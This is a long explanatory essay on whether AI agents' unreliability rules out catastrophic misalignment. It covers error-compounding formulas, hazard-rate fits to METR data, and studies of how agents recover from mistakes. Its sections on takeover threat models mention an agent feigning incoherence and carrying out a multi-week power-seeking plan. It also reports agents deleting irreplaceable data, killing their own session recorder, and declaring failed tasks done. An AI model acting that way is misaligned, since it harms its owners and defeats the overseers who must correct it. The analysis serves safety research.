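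A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* distinguishes relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could if slightly rearranged. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do vastly more. The competence premise needs only absolute coherence, so evidence of wasted effort and internal conflict does little to refute it, while evidence that agents cannot stay coherent over a long task does much more.

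gwern's amoebas are also helpless from the start. An AI agent would first have to gain its advantage over people, and the sceptics' claim is that its mistakes would expose it while people could still respond. Humans gained their own advantage over thousands of years of trial and error, and no other species was in a position to switch them off after a failure.

Langosco expects that sufficiently general systems will eventually stop making mistakes that people can exploit, such as failing to notice that a programmer could shut them down. This could take a long time, judging by the game of Go. Years after Go programs surpassed the best human players, researchers used a much weaker program to find a strategy that beat one of the strongest programs. That is encouraging for anyone who has to contain a powerful agent, but the researchers could play as many games as they liked against an opponent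 that did not learn from its losses.

### Harm without a scheming agent

Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherent systems to pose risks that resemble industrial accidents or misinformation. In its post about *The Hot Mess of AI*, Anthropic gives the example of a system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Accidents like this could become worse even as agents improve. People entrust more capable systems with broader and more consequential tasks, as *The Hot Mess of AI* points out, so each failure can do more damage. The number of failures can also rise. If agents halve their failure rate while firms give them ten times as many jobs, there will be five times as many failures.

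Sohl-Dickstein takes some comfort in his view that incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development", whereas a supercoherent system might cooperate until its goals conflicted with people's. Jakub doubts that incoherence is so visible and asks whether anyone found it obvious that the image generator DALL-E 2 was incoherent. A clever enough system could pretend to be less coherent than it was. Some faults are also too rare to find in advance. If an agent does something disastrous once in 50,000 jobs, a developer who tests it on 1,000 will probably miss it.

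Harm could also build up with no single disaster. Jakub reports that in later discussions Sohl-Dickstein found it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes. No agent would need to have a plan or seize control. Organisations might hand over one task at a time because agents did it more cheaply on average, and the staff who knew how to do or check the work would leave. After enough of these decisions, it could be very difficult to take the work back, even if the agents kept failing.

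An agent also does not need to supply the plan if a person does. In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein listed dangers he found at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. They include terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, a regime using it to keep everyone compliant forever, and one company winning the AI race and steering the future badly. In each case people provide the goal and the persistence. They can also check the agent's work and repeat failed steps, so its unreliability would matter less than if it worked alone.

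Sceptics can accept most of this. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect accidents, and they rely on the early ones to make organisations more careful. They differ from people who hold the accident view over whether people could recover. A disaster that kills thousands still leaves the survivors able to investigate and change the rules. Accidents would have to take away that ability as well to cause the permanent loss of control that the classical argument describes. Growing dependence on agents could do this, but slowly, and people would have time to reverse it if they wanted to. The accident view is therefore a strong argument for safety work on unreliable agents, but a weaker one for expecting an existential catastrophe.

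### The questions that divide the sides

Much of this disagreement turns on questions that evidence can help to answer.

- Do errors compound, or do agents repair them? If mistakes stay in the work, an agent's chance of finishing a long plan soon becomes tiny. If agents notice most mistakes and undo them, length matters much less.
- Is reliability rising, and in real work as well as in tests? Anyone who calls the gap temporary needs both to be true, because an agent could improve on tasks that software can score and stay erratic elsewhere.
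- Are failures random or directed? Random failures would look like accidents, and fewer of them would mean less harm. Failures that kept pushing towards the same unwanted result would suggest a wrong goal, which a more dependable agent would pursue more effectively.
- How much reliability does harm need? The answer depends on whether the threat is a long secret campaign or an attack that an agent can repeat until it works.
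- Is safe behaviour equally brittle? Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to stay within the scope that users have authorised. If that training fails as unpredictably as everything else an agent does, the unreliability that sceptics find reassuring also weakens one of the main protections against harm.

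## The mathematics of errors compounding over a long task

LeCun's formula takes one line. If an agent has a chance e of making an error at each step, its chance of getting through n steps without one is

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. Its chance of success halves about every 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to about 690 steps, but any agent that sometimes makes errors will still probably fail a long enough task.

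Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at any other. It also assumes that errors cannot be undone, so a single error spoils the whole task.

### What repair does to the formula

The usual version of the argument treats each token, a word or word fragment that a language model produces, as a step. At an error rate of 1% per token, only about one 700-token answer in 1,100 would be free of errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that models write many pages of coherent text. They also cite gwern's observation that a model can write down a mistaken answer and then correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.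 A defender of the formula could reply that the error rate per token is far below 1%, but that leaves the harder question of whether the chance of a correct answer has to decline exponentially with length.

Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, and the rest are fatal. The formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 500 steps | Success over 5,000 steps |
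|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 50% | 8% | practically zero |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. This greatly improves the agent's success rate on a 500-step task, but the rate still falls exponentially with task length, and the agent fails almost every 5,000-step task.

Miranda describes a different kind of recovery, in which no error is fatal. The agent is either on track or off track, and when it is off track, it has a chance q of getting back at each step. Its chance of being on track settles at q/(q + e), however long the task. With e at 1% and q at 10%, that is 91%. An agent that errs as often as LeCun's can therefore work indefinitely, as long as all its errors are reversible. Miranda leaves open which model better describes a system that checks its own output with a tool such as a proof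 checker.

Arbuzov and colleagues attack the formula from another side, by arguing that few tokens matter. Most follow almost automatically from the text before them, while a small number of key tokens carry a factual claim or a logical step. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on all the others. Everything depends on how fast k grows. If it grows with the square root of n, a 10,000-token text has 100 key tokens, and with a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere it would be right 37% of the time. LeCun's formula would put the chance at practically zero. If k stops growing altogether, so does the risk.

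This is a good account of how the formula could fail, but the evidence for it is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark. Their main figure, that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are key, also weakens their case. If the share stays at 9% as a text gets longer, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, only slower. For agents, reliability would depend on how many consequential decisions a task contains. Writing a program to a fixed specification may require most of those decisions early on, but a plan that people are trying to stop would require new ones each time they responded.

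### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to whole tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute that the task would take a person. Success then declines like a radioactive isotope, and the agent's 50% time horizon T is its half-life:

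P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

In this model, the agent succeeds at 50% of tasks of length T, 25% at 2T and 6% at 4T. Its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is about a third of T, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent that can do one day's work is therefore less reliable over two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of finishing both.

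Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is doubtful. The formula with r shows that an agent that repairs 90% of its errors also has an exponential curve, so we can't tell from the curve's shape what share of its errors an agent repairs.

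The longer version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) adds that, for any curve, cutting the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task lengthens the horizon at every success rate by that factor. In METR's early data, the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same pace, which suggests that newer agents were failing less often throughout a task, not only near its beginning or end.

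### Hamilton's reanalysis

Ord's model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, did not fit the human results in METR's data. People succeeded at about half of tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

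P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1 the hazard rate falls with time, and if k is above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate after all. He put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The change matters most far from the 50% horizon:

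| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4T | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k improves an agent's chance of success on long tasks and reduces it on short ones. This weakens the sceptical argument by making very long plans less hopeless, but supports it by making routine dependability harder to reach.

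Ord saw an important gap between people and agents here, since k had barely changed as models improved. But the human figure is less reliable than it seems. Ord had earlier pointed out that a group of people with different abilities would show a falling hazard rate even if each person's rate was constant. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR also gives people an eight-hour limit that agents don't have, and the human completion times come only from those who persist and succeed.

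### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the table below shows what different curves imply about its 80% and 99% horizons, and about its chance of completing a task that would take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. METR uses the log-logistic curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the curve's average slope as about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The steeper Weibull curve uses a k of 0.9, the top of the range that Hamilton found for leading models.

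| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 0.01% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 3.4 hours | 6.5 minutes | 0.08% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 4% |
| Log-logistic, average slope | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 10% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. Ord reports that the log-logistic curve puts the 99% horizon about 20 times as far out as the Weibull does, compared with about six times using the rounded values here. The exact ratio depends on the slope fitted to each model, and slopes vary a lot. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a reanalysis, reports an unusually flat slope for Claude Opus 4.6. With that slope, even the log-logistic curve would put the 99% horizon of a 12-hour agent at 22 seconds.

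The log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right. The curves nearly coincide around 50% reliability, where METR's tasks are most informative, and diverge where there is little evidence. METR cannot yet measure 99% reliability, and it has few long tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's original suite, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving.

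Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. None of the curves in the table has this flat stretch, although all of them have to pass through the 2-to-30-minute range on the way to a 99% horizon.

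### Whether the hazard rate really falls

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because METR compares tasks of different lengths rather than recording when an agent goes wrong within a single task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be the easier ones, and the hazard rate will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

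Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The success rate drops by 27% between zero-length and one-hour tasks, but by only 4% of its remaining value between 15-hour and 16-hour tasks, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the combined curve would conclude that agents make fewer mistakes later in a task. Ord warned about this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

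Zhao proves in a preprint that this problem applies to the usual curves in general. Any log-logistic curve with an exponent β of 1 or less (METR's average slope corresponds to about 0.87) could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. It could also come from tasks whose hazard rates rise, if they differ enough in difficulty. The same is true of any Weibull curve with k below 1. Hamilton's result therefore holds as a description of how success varies across METR's tasks, but it does not show how the hazard rate changes within a task.

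Zhao gets around the problem by using repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. Two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours if the hazard rate rises within a task, and less likely if it falls. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results pointed to a rising rate.

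This is suggestive, but the data cannot confirm the test's assumptions that attempts are independent, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. In METR's newer release, nine of ten leading models appear to have a rising hazard rate, but none clearly does when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people doing. The apparent rise could also come from a loose link between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for an agent. If some tasks near an agent's horizon are easy for it and others are out of reach, as METR found with GPT-5, repeated attempts at the same task will agree, and that agreement will look like a rising hazard in the test. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, which Zhao then checked.

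### Errors that lead to more errors

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that LeCun's assumption of independent errors is wrong, and that agents do worse on long tasks than it predicts. They collected 23,392 attempts by ten open-weight models at 396 tasks, sorted into four length bands from under five minutes to over two hours. They predicted success on longer tasks by raising a model's success rate on short tasks to a power that reflects the extra steps. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it should have succeeded at about 33% of tasks with four times as many steps (0.758⁴), but it succeeded at only 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues conclude that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick to it.

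Their full results don't support that as a general conclusion. When the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than independence predicts on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. Average success was 50.5% on those tasks and about the same, 52.1%, on tasks of more than two hours. That looks more like Hamilton's flattening curve than an accelerating decline. Khanal and colleagues also point to attempts that end before the first subtask is complete, which for GLM-4.5 Air rose from 1% of attempts on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But an agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate errors, and the longer tasks may be harder from the start.

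Their theory has a more basic problem. They derive a bound in which positive correlation between errors lowers the chance that every step succeeds. But if the error rate at each step stays fixed, positive correlation raises that chance, because the errors cluster in fewer attempts and more attempts have none. In the extreme case, an agent with a 1% error rate fails either at every step or at none, so it completes 500 steps 99% of the time, compared with 0.7% when errors are independent.

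Contagion, where one error makes later errors more likely, can hurt an agent when errors are repairable, because it reduces the share of errors that the agent repairs. If that share, r, falls from 90% to 50%, the chance of success over 500 steps drops from 61% to 8%. Contagion makes no difference under LeCun's own assumptions, because the first error already ends the task.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) provides direct evidence of contagion from a very simple task. Models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total, which requires no planning. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and past errors in a model's history caused new ones. Models kept going for longer when they could see only their most recent turns. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) notes that larger models in that study were just as prone to the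 effect, but that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Contagion may therefore be much weaker in reasoning models than in the models that prompted the concern.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hamilton's curve describes how success falls from shorter tasks to longer ones, while Sinha and colleagues measured what happens within a single task. Agents could become more error-prone as they work and still produce his curve if tasks differ enough in difficulty. Khanal and colleagues do contradict Hamilton, since they also compare tasks of different lengths, but most of their data fit his curve. To find out what happens within realistic tasks, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and run each version many times, as Zhao suggests. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), still lists as an open problem whether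 any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### What this implies for a plan lasting weeks

The agent with a 12-hour horizon has about one chance in 10,000 of completing a plan that would take a human four working weeks if the hazard rate is constant, one in 27 if k is 0.6, and one in 10 on METR's curve. A sceptic who relies on the constant rate can treat such a plan as practically impossible. On the other two curves, the plan would usually fail, but a few dozen independent attempts would probably include a success. These figures extrapolate far beyond the tasks METR has measured.

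The curves also give different odds for an agent that has already lasted two weeks. With a constant hazard rate, past success doesn't improve its odds, and it has a 1% chance of lasting two more. If k is 0.6 within the task itself, it has a 33% chance. Early survival would then be a warning sign, since an agent that had got through the opening stages of a harmful plan would be much more likely to finish it. If the hazard rate instead rises within a task, as Zhao's results hint, early survival would be a weaker sign that the agent will finish, and delay would help the people trying to stop it.

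The ability to repair errors could matter more than any of this. On the most pessimistic curve, which has a constant hazard rate, the agent completes each one-hour piece of the 160-hour plan 94% of the time. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed piece once without harm, its chance of finishing the whole plan rises from 0.01% to about 60%. With two retries per piece, the chance is 97%. But if one failure in ten is irreversible, the chance is at most 39% however many times the agent retries, and if half of failures are irreversible, it is at most about 1%.

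In much ordinary software work, an agent can check its results and redo failed steps, but a bid for power would probably include steps that it could take only once. The compounding argument is therefore strongest against plans that depend on many such one-time steps, and weak against long work that an agent can check and redo in private.

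## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

An agent that repairs 99% of its errors can finish tasks that an agent repairing half of them would almost never finish. How often agents repair their errors depends on the kind of repair needed, and good results with one kind are weak evidence about another.

- **Revising an answer:** a model reviews what it has written, with no new information, and decides whether to change it.
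- **Backtracking:** a model abandons a line of reasoning part-way through and tries another before it answers.
- **Error recovery:** an agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment, and must get back on course in an environment that its mistake has changed.

Revising and backtracking are forms of self-correction, and they are easy because nothing outside the text has changed. But an agent that has sent a payment twice has to discover the mistake and then persuade someone to return the money.

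### Checking before acting

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked language models to review their own answers to reasoning problems without any hint about whether the answers were right. Accuracy did not improve, and sometimes it fell. In their survey of work on long tasks, Chen and colleagues also conclude that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless something outside the model checks the answers.

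A model can lower its accuracy by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it gets 70% of problems right at first. If its review corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 15% of the right ones, it gains 9 points and loses 10.5. Its accuracy falls to 68.5%, even though it is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Developers then trained models to correct themselves. SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts. The model answers, then tries again. Training rewards a correct second answer and adds a bonus if it improves on the first. Without the bonus, a model could earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

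The Chinese company DeepSeek used a less direct method for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. Training rewarded mainly the final answer, and checking and backtracking emerged without anyone rewarding them separately. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same problem, scores each one, and compares it with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The correct attempts then become more probable as a whole, including any passage where the model rechecked a sum and changed course.

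This reward encourages an agent to notice a mistake only when doing so improves the score. An agent that deletes something valuable but still passes the final test gets the same reward as one that passes without doing damage, unless the grader checks for damage.

### Errors in a model's own history

A model may be able to recognise an error but not look for it. Self-Correction Bench, a 2025 test, placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models without reasoning training often corrected the user's error but continued from their own as if it were correct. Adding "Wait" after the error made them much more likely to correct it, which suggests they could recognise the error but did not start checking.

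In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, apart from any effect of the conversation getting longer. They rewrote the history of the running-total task so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

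Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models even when every earlier answer was wrong, but prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to complete the task rather than continue the pattern in their context, or that starting each turn without the reasoning from earlier turns may help.

The reasoning models did not find and fix the old errors, though. Their reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers. Ignoring past answers works for a running total, because all the numbers needed to compute it are still in the conversation, but it would not help an agent that had overwritten the only copy of a file.

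When asked to recheck their totals at every turn, Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that agents similarly repeated earlier mistakes in 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in a simulated household. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

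### What happens after an agent's first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on longer and more realistic tasks: 1,851 working in a computer terminal, 565 repairing real software projects, and 102 analyzing biological data. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

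In runs with such a mistake, the agent solved the task only 30.5% of the time. It never acknowledged the error in 38.5% of these runs, and in 72.6% it kept issuing new actions or declared the task done. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into 78 types. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, were the largest group at 45%, but about two thirds of them resulted from an earlier error. Reasoning and memory errors were more often the original cause. For example, an agent might assume that a program is installed and then issue a series of commands that cannot work without it.

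Comparing software repair with terminal work shows that noticing a mistake and fixing it are separate problems. In software repair, the agents' reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of tasks because a failing test exposed the error and a passing test confirmed the fix. In terminal work, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment, though differences in task difficulty could explain part of it. They describe both this comparison and the recovery figures as directional, with some supporting analyses still pending.

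The 30.5% figure is also lower than the compounding formula's r, the share of all errors that agents repair, because of how Rahman and colleagues define mistakes and recovery. They count a step as a mistake only if it leads away from any path that could still solve the task, so they may leave out slips that an agent can easily undo. They also define recovery as solving the task, so an agent that repairs its first mistake but fails for another reason counts as not having recovered.

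Errors clustered strongly. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering occurs because an agent that builds on a false assumption will keep taking steps that annotators mark as wrong. But hard tasks also contain more errors of every kind, which would produce clustering even if no error caused another.

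In 84% of failed runs in software and terminal work, the last step looked correct on its own. In about 43% of failures, annotators could find no single decisive mistake because several weak decisions had added up. A safeguard designed to detect the moment a run goes wrong would have nothing clear to detect in those cases.

### Evidence that agents do not use

Agents sometimes have the information they need to notice a mistake but don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, checked whether agents had such information in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned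 it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent fell into the same loop in another form. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

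Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, so their sample excludes any agent that fully repaired its mistake and finished the task. The absence of complete repairs is therefore much less surprising than it sounds. A language model did all the annotation, with no check of its agreement with human annotators. The finding about unused evidence is more informative, because it shows that many failures did not come from a lack of information. However, a contradiction is easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed.

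The same study shows that a failure can easily be blamed on the wrong cause. In one set of 58 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped 26, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Most of these failures were originally labeled as the fault of the web-browsing agent or another helper.

Some kinds of error are much easier for agents to recover from than others. *Agent-Diff* (2026) used a language model to label 4,032 runs by nine models on business-software tasks. When agents had the documentation, they recovered from 54.8% of execution errors, where a call fails and returns a message they can act on. With or without documentation, they recovered from none of the errors in which they had skipped part of the task, which produce no such message.

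Fixing only some errors may also make little difference to the result. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that recovered from all their errors completed more tasks, but those that recovered from only some did about as well as those that recovered from none. Agents that recovered from one error tended to recover better from later errors of the same type, but there was little evidence that they recovered better from other types. An agent may therefore learn to handle one type of error during a task and remain just as vulnerable to others.

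### Damage in runs that succeed

A run can be scored as solved even when the agent made a mistake that nobody repaired. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then worked, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. In another solved run, the agent killed the process that was recording its session.

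Their audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, successful and failed, so at most about one run in 39 contained one. The exact rate is uncertain because the two language models that judged the actions disagreed more about these cases than about most others. None of the unsafe actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in long runs, when agents were freeing disk space or other resources to keep going. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a list of forbidden commands would probably miss many of them too.

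These cases weaken the sceptical argument in one respect. The compounding formula treats a serious error as ending the task, but here the agent made a serious error that harmed its owner and completed the task anyway. The mistakes that stop an agent only partly overlap with those that harm other people, so an agent can become better at finishing tasks without becoming safer to leave unsupervised.

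### Recovery as a separate skill

Benchmarks that score only final results cannot distinguish an agent that rarely runs into problems from one that handles them well. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. It measures recovery only on the tasks the agent completed in the normal run.

The main fault is a lost acknowledgement. For example, an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, and the service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the charge went through. If it repeats the request, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up when the request did not go through, the payment never happens. The safe course is to check the account before deciding whether to retry.

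Two small open models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, completed 84% of normal runs but recovered in only 47% of the matching runs with a fault. More capable models did no better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 completed 81% and 78% of normal runs, but recovered in 21% and 22% of cases under a rule of repeating any failed call up to three times. Gemini left a duplicate action in 66% of its runs.

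The outcome depended heavily on when the fault struck. Sah and colleagues compared the simple retry rule with one that checks the state of the service before retrying, using Gemini and GLM on four of the workflows:

| When the fault struck | Recovery by repeating the call | Recovery by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% |
| Part-way through the change | 0% | 26% |
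| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking first helped a great deal when the only uncertainty was whether the change had happened. It helped less with a half-finished change, because the agent also needed a way to repair it. All the successes with half-finished changes came from one workflow, in which a public query could show which part of the change was already in place.

UndoBench is good evidence that success in normal conditions does not guarantee recovery, but weaker evidence that the models themselves can't recover. The test imposed the retry rules, so it does not show how often a capable agent left to its own judgement would check the account. The faults also came from outside, not from the agent's own mistakes. The main test had only 12 workflows, so the confidence interval around Gemini's 21% runs from 3% to 44%.

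Changing the services made more difference than any change to the agent. When every service recognised and ignored repeated requests, Gemini and GLM recovered 97% of the time. Much of an agent's apparent ability to recover can therefore come from the systems around it. Banks and software companies have good reasons to build services that tolerate repeated requests, and those services will keep some of an agent's mistakes from causing it to fail, whatever its goals are.

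How an error is presented to a model also affects how the model responds. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the text of an error message the same but varied its place in the conversation and the guidance and history around it. Across 13 open models, these changes affected whether a model retried the call, corrected it or stopped. A recovery layer based on the results raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a separate set of 24 tasks that included both visible failures and silent corruption.

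Rahman and colleagues compared four agent frameworks and found the same pattern of unrepaired mistakes in all of them. They concluded that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the framework. Woo and colleagues give a reason to think the framework may matter. The four frameworks ran different sets of tasks, so the comparison could easily miss an effect that appears when researchers change one feature at a time.

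### Tests and reviewers

An agent doesn't have to find its own mistakes if a test or another model can find them. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs they studied. They estimated this from the records and did not rerun the agents with a reviewer in place.

Current models are poor reviewers of long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but the models erred in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failed software runs, while GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them, but about two in five of its alarms were false.

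Training on 1,904 runs with a label on every step helped Scout, a much smaller verifier with 4 billion parameters, do better. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by an agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological analysis. The last result is encouraging because Scout's training included no biology. But this method selects a finished attempt rather than repairing one, and it requires several attempts in separate copies of the environment so that the rejected ones do no harm.

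### A million steps without an error

A striking example of outside repair is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. When leading reasoning models had to write out the whole solution in one go, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

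MAKER uses a separate call to a language model for every move:

1. The model receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns one move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.
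3. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then makes that move.

If each vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case, the chance that the correct answer wins is

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing all s steps is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

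| Votes ahead (k) | 1 error in 1,000 votes | 1 error in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% | practically zero |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the error rate per step by a small fraction, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed every move correctly using a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

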